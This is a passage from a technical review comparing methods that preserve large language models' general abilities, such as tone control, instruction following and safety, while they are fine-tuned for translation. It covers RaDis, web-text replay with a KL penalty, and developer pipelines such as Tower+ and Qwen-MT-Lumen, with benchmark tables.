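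Training on the mixture raised the average COMET score from 0.7903 to 0.8182, while the 89,000 pairs raised it to 0.8093 and the 178,000 pairs to 0.8145. The table shows how the other abilities changed. Its middle column gives the larger of the two losses from the runs without paragraphs.

| Ability | Pairs only | Pairs and paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tone (accuracy) | −0.198 | −0.025 |
| Informal tone (accuracy) | −0.110 | −0.007 |
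| Pronouns, German to English (accuracy) | −0.073 | +0.021 |
| Pronouns, Russian to English (accuracy) | −0.075 | −0.035 |
| Technical text, English to Chinese (COMET) | −0.022 | +0.009 |

The remaining losses in tone, 0.025 and 0.007, are small enough to be chance.

The run with 178,000 pairs had as many examples as the mixture and, at the same batch size, as many update steps, so longer training can't explain the mixture's advantage. Unlike the pairs, the paragraphs contain several connected sentences and have no translation prompt, and they are probably longer. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped. Translation quality improved most from English to Chinese, a language LLaMA had seen little of in pretraining, but from English to German it was slightly below both comparison runs.

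The team tested one model, LLaMA-7B, and one ratio. Bethune and colleagues found that 1% of pretraining data was enough to protect general text prediction, but this experiment doesn't show whether that small a share would protect tone. LLaMA-7B is also a base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain documents preserve what a model learned in instruction tuning.

### Explanations written by the model itself

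The instruction data behind most chat models is private, so outsiders can't mix it into their fine-tuning data. In *Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have the model write a substitute. Their method, RaDis, uses the explanations that chat models often give after a translation.

1. The original model sees a translation request followed by the reference translation, and continues the text. It usually adds an explanation, such as the meaning of a phrase or some background on the subject.
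2. A program attaches this explanation to the reference translation.
3. The model trains on the combined answer.

For a request *x*, a translation *y* and an explanation *r*, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

The first term is the ordinary translation loss. The second term keeps the model's own way of writing probable, so general prose stays in the training data. The explanations don't have to be correct. For example, after a sentence about the dinosaur Hesperonychus, Mistral 7B added several paragraphs that placed the dinosaur's fossils in Colorado and Utah, although they come from Alberta.

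Wu and colleagues used LoRA to train three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each on roughly 100,000 human translations between English and Czech, Chinese, German and Russian. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. One column shows a common alternative, which is to mix two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, into the translation data.

| Test | Original | Translations only | With public instructions | RaDis |
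|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English (COMET) | 82.92 | 85.34 | 85.55 | 85.43 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 8.58 | 3.83 | 7.67 | 8.43 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 99.8% | 27.1% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.7% | 28.4% | 72.1% | 88.3% |

Models trained with RaDis learned to translate as well as models given ordinary fine-tuning, and they kept nearly all of their other abilities. In another test, adding explanations to a quarter of the examples prevented most of the loss in following instructions and answering safely, but preserving mathematical ability required explanations in more of the examples.

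Explanations from other models also protected the model's abilities, though less well. Mistral's MT-Bench score was 7.57 with its own explanations, 7.00 with those of the much larger Llama 3 70B, and 1.94 with none. So most of the protection came from having explanations, and a smaller part from Mistral having written them.

The position of the model's own text also matters. When the team instead added the original model's translation as a second answer to each request, LLaMA-2 kept its general abilities but hardly improved at translation. Its COMET score for translation from English was 73.3, compared with 82.6 for RaDis. Two different answers to one request must share the same probability, whereas an explanation comes after the translation and takes no probability from it.

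The team also used prompts that explicitly asked for formal or informal German, although no training prompt had mentioned tone. Each cell gives the accuracy on formal requests, then on informal ones.

| Model | Original | Translations only | RaDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 74.0, 91.4 | 82.9, 26.0 | 87.3, 72.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.9, 73.9 | 82.4, 25.9 | 83.0, 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 81.1, 98.7 | 81.9, 53.9 | 94.3, 87.0 |

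Averaged over both kinds of request, Qwen kept all of its control and LLaMA-2 kept most of it. Mistral avoided only about a third of the loss, even though its MT-Bench score hardly fell. RaDis still did better on tone than most of the methods that Scholz and colleagues tested without control examples, but their training set was about ten times as large, so the results are only roughly comparable.

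With RaDis, the model also learns to add an explanation after its translations, which a translation product would have to remove.

### Web text and a penalty for drifting

Riemer and colleagues use public web text in place of the pretraining data, which developers rarely publish. For every training example, they add one or more passages from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and train the model to predict them token by token. They also add a KL penalty on the new task:

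L = loss on the new task + β × KL(fine-tuned model ‖ original model)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. With LoRA, switching off the added matrices restores the original predictions, so there is no need to keep a second copy of the model in memory.

The table averages the results for the four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, whose other abilities fell so much after training on 1,000 examples per task.

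| Web passages per example | β | Points lost on general benchmarks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Using one passage per example with the weaker penalty prevented about four fifths of the loss in other abilities and kept the full gain on the task, while the stronger penalty prevented all of the loss but gave up two fifths of the gain. Extra passages helped little. With the weaker penalty, the loss was 2.0 points with either three or seven passages per example. The largest model still lost the most, 5.3 points with one passage and the weaker penalty, compared with 1.3 for the smallest.

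All of these runs used a learning rate of 0.0001. Joshi and colleagues prevented most forgetting in other experiments by lowering the rate, so a lower rate might provide part of this benefit without extra data. The study didn't test translation. In the Spanish runs by Scholz and colleagues, a KL penalty on the translation examples didn't help with tone, and they didn't combine the penalty with web text.

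Riemer and colleagues also had the models generate their own replay examples, but the examples were too similar to help much. RaDis may avoid this problem because every explanation starts from a different sentence.

### How developers build models for both purposes

Companies that release translation models can afford to change the whole training process. *Tower+*, the 2025 family from Unbabel, went through four stages.

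1. **Continued pretraining** on 32 billion tokens, about two thirds of them monolingual and one third parallel, plus 1% instruction data. The team then merged the resulting parameters with those of the original base model, which recovered some general ability.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning** on 1.3 million examples, of which only 22% were translation tasks. These included changes between formal and informal style. Most of the rest was mathematics, code and general questions.
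3. **Preference optimisation**, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Some of the pairs were machine translations and the same translations after correction by professional linguists.
4. **Reinforcement learning** on tasks that a program can check, such as putting every date in a translation into a given format.

The table compares Tower+ with an earlier Tower model and with general chat models built on the same base models. M-ArenaHard is the percentage of a model's open-ended answers that a judge model rates above those of Qwen2.5 72B. The last column scores, from 1 to 6, how well each model follows requests included in English-to-Chinese translation tasks.

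| Model | Translation (XCOMET) | IFEval | M-ArenaHard | IF-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower-v2 70B | 83.7 | 51.2 | 4.0 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 88.4 | 50.0 | 5.49 |
| Tower+ 72B | 83.7 | 89.0 | 54.5 | 5.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.3 | 66.9 | 13.4 | 5.07 |
| Tower+ 9B | 84.4 | 83.8 | 33.5 | 4.85 |

The 72B model translates as well as its predecessor and follows instructions about as well as Qwen. The 9B model follows general instructions much better than Gemma 2 but does slightly worse on requests within translations. Rei and colleagues write that it beats Gemma 2 on those requests too, which doesn't match their scores for Chinese.

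They also tested what each training stage contributes. Continued pretraining raised translation quality by 3.3 points across all languages, but by only 0.8 in the seven with the most data, and it made the model worse at open-ended chat. The team questions whether future models will need continued pretraining. Preference optimisation improved everything. Reinforcement learning helped mainly on IFEval, and that gain disappeared when the team removed badly formatted examples from the training data.

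Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAX2*, point out that Tower+ 9B does poorly on hard coding and mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3 chat models on parallel data alone, updating the four lowest layers and then the top fifteen, and kept the middle layers frozen. The trained models performed about as well as the originals on 15 reasoning datasets. Translation into Swahili improved greatly in the 8B model, though translation into Thai got slightly worse. This suggests that choosing which layers to train can partly replace extra data.

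Mixing general instructions into the training data doesn't necessarily preserve a model's ability to follow requests about translation. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 on a mixture that included 30% of instruction data from the original model, which only a developer with access to that data can replay. Translation improved at all three model sizes, but the report gives no scores for following instructions. *Index-Translate* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 12B version scored 0.29 on IFMTBench, compared with 0.88 for the paper's own 9B model. The paper didn't test Gemma 3, so the size of any loss is unknown. TranslateGemma was also trained with a single fixed prompt that asks only for a translation, which may have limited it to that format. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a similar mixture, with 42% general instructions and 25%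 translation, meant to restore the instruction following that continued pretraining may have weakened.

Li and colleagues kept the skills apart at first. They trained separate copies of a model for general translation, for translation with instructions, and for internet memes. Half of the tokens in the instruction copy's fine-tuning data came from general tasks. They then averaged the parameters:

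merged model = 0.8 × general translation + 0.1 × instructions + 0.1 × memes

Finally, they used on-policy distillation on tasks where the merged model was still weak. This works like self-distillation, but with the matching specialist as the teacher. The 9B version beat the chat model Qwen3.5 9B on translation and on translation requests, but scored 66.6% on a multilingual version of MMLU, against Qwen's 75.9%. It started from Qwen's base model, so part of this gap may come from training it never received rather than from knowledge it lost.

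*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how different training signals affect the two goals in Lumen, Alibaba's 14B model. The table gives the percentage of outputs that scored at least 4 out of 5 after each stage.

| Stage | Requests followed | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining and SFT | 69.5 | 74.8 |
| Preference optimisation for quality | 76.8 | 89.4 |
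| On-policy distillation from a 32B chat model | 82.1 | 91.3 |
| Automatic checks and repairs | 83.4 | 92.0 |

Rewarding quality improved quality most, and a teacher that was better at following instructions then improved both quality and instruction-following. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 and 94.0 on the same test. Lumen's scores may be somewhat inflated, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the test and had also supplied the quality scores in training. The paper reports no tests of general abilities, so Lumen may have lost some of them.

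### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the developer needs | Extra cost | Abilities tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual paragraphs | Ordinary documents | Twice as many examples | Tone, technical text, pronouns, idioms |
| RaDis | A chat model that explains its translations | 4 GPU-hours of writing, and longer answers to train on | Conversation, safety, mathematics, tone |
| Web text and KL penalty | Public web text and the original model | About twice the computation at one passage per example | Six general benchmarks |
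| Examples of each ability | Varied requests or prompts for every ability | Small (2,400 examples per million in the Spanish runs) | Mainly the abilities in the examples |
| Full training process | Large datasets and strong models as teachers or judges | Billions of training tokens | Translation, and in some cases general abilities |

Wu and colleagues report that RaDis took 20 GPU-hours in total, while the first 7B Tower model took 80 GPU-days of continued pretraining and another 200 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, though it translated better than the RaDis model.

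Examples of a known ability are easy to add, but in the Spanish runs they protected little beyond requests worded like the examples. Paragraphs, explanations and web text protect abilities that nobody listed in advance. However, each of these three studies used only one amount of task data, ranging from 1,000 examples per task to roughly 100,000 in total, so they don't show how much extra text a run on millions of sentence pairs would need.
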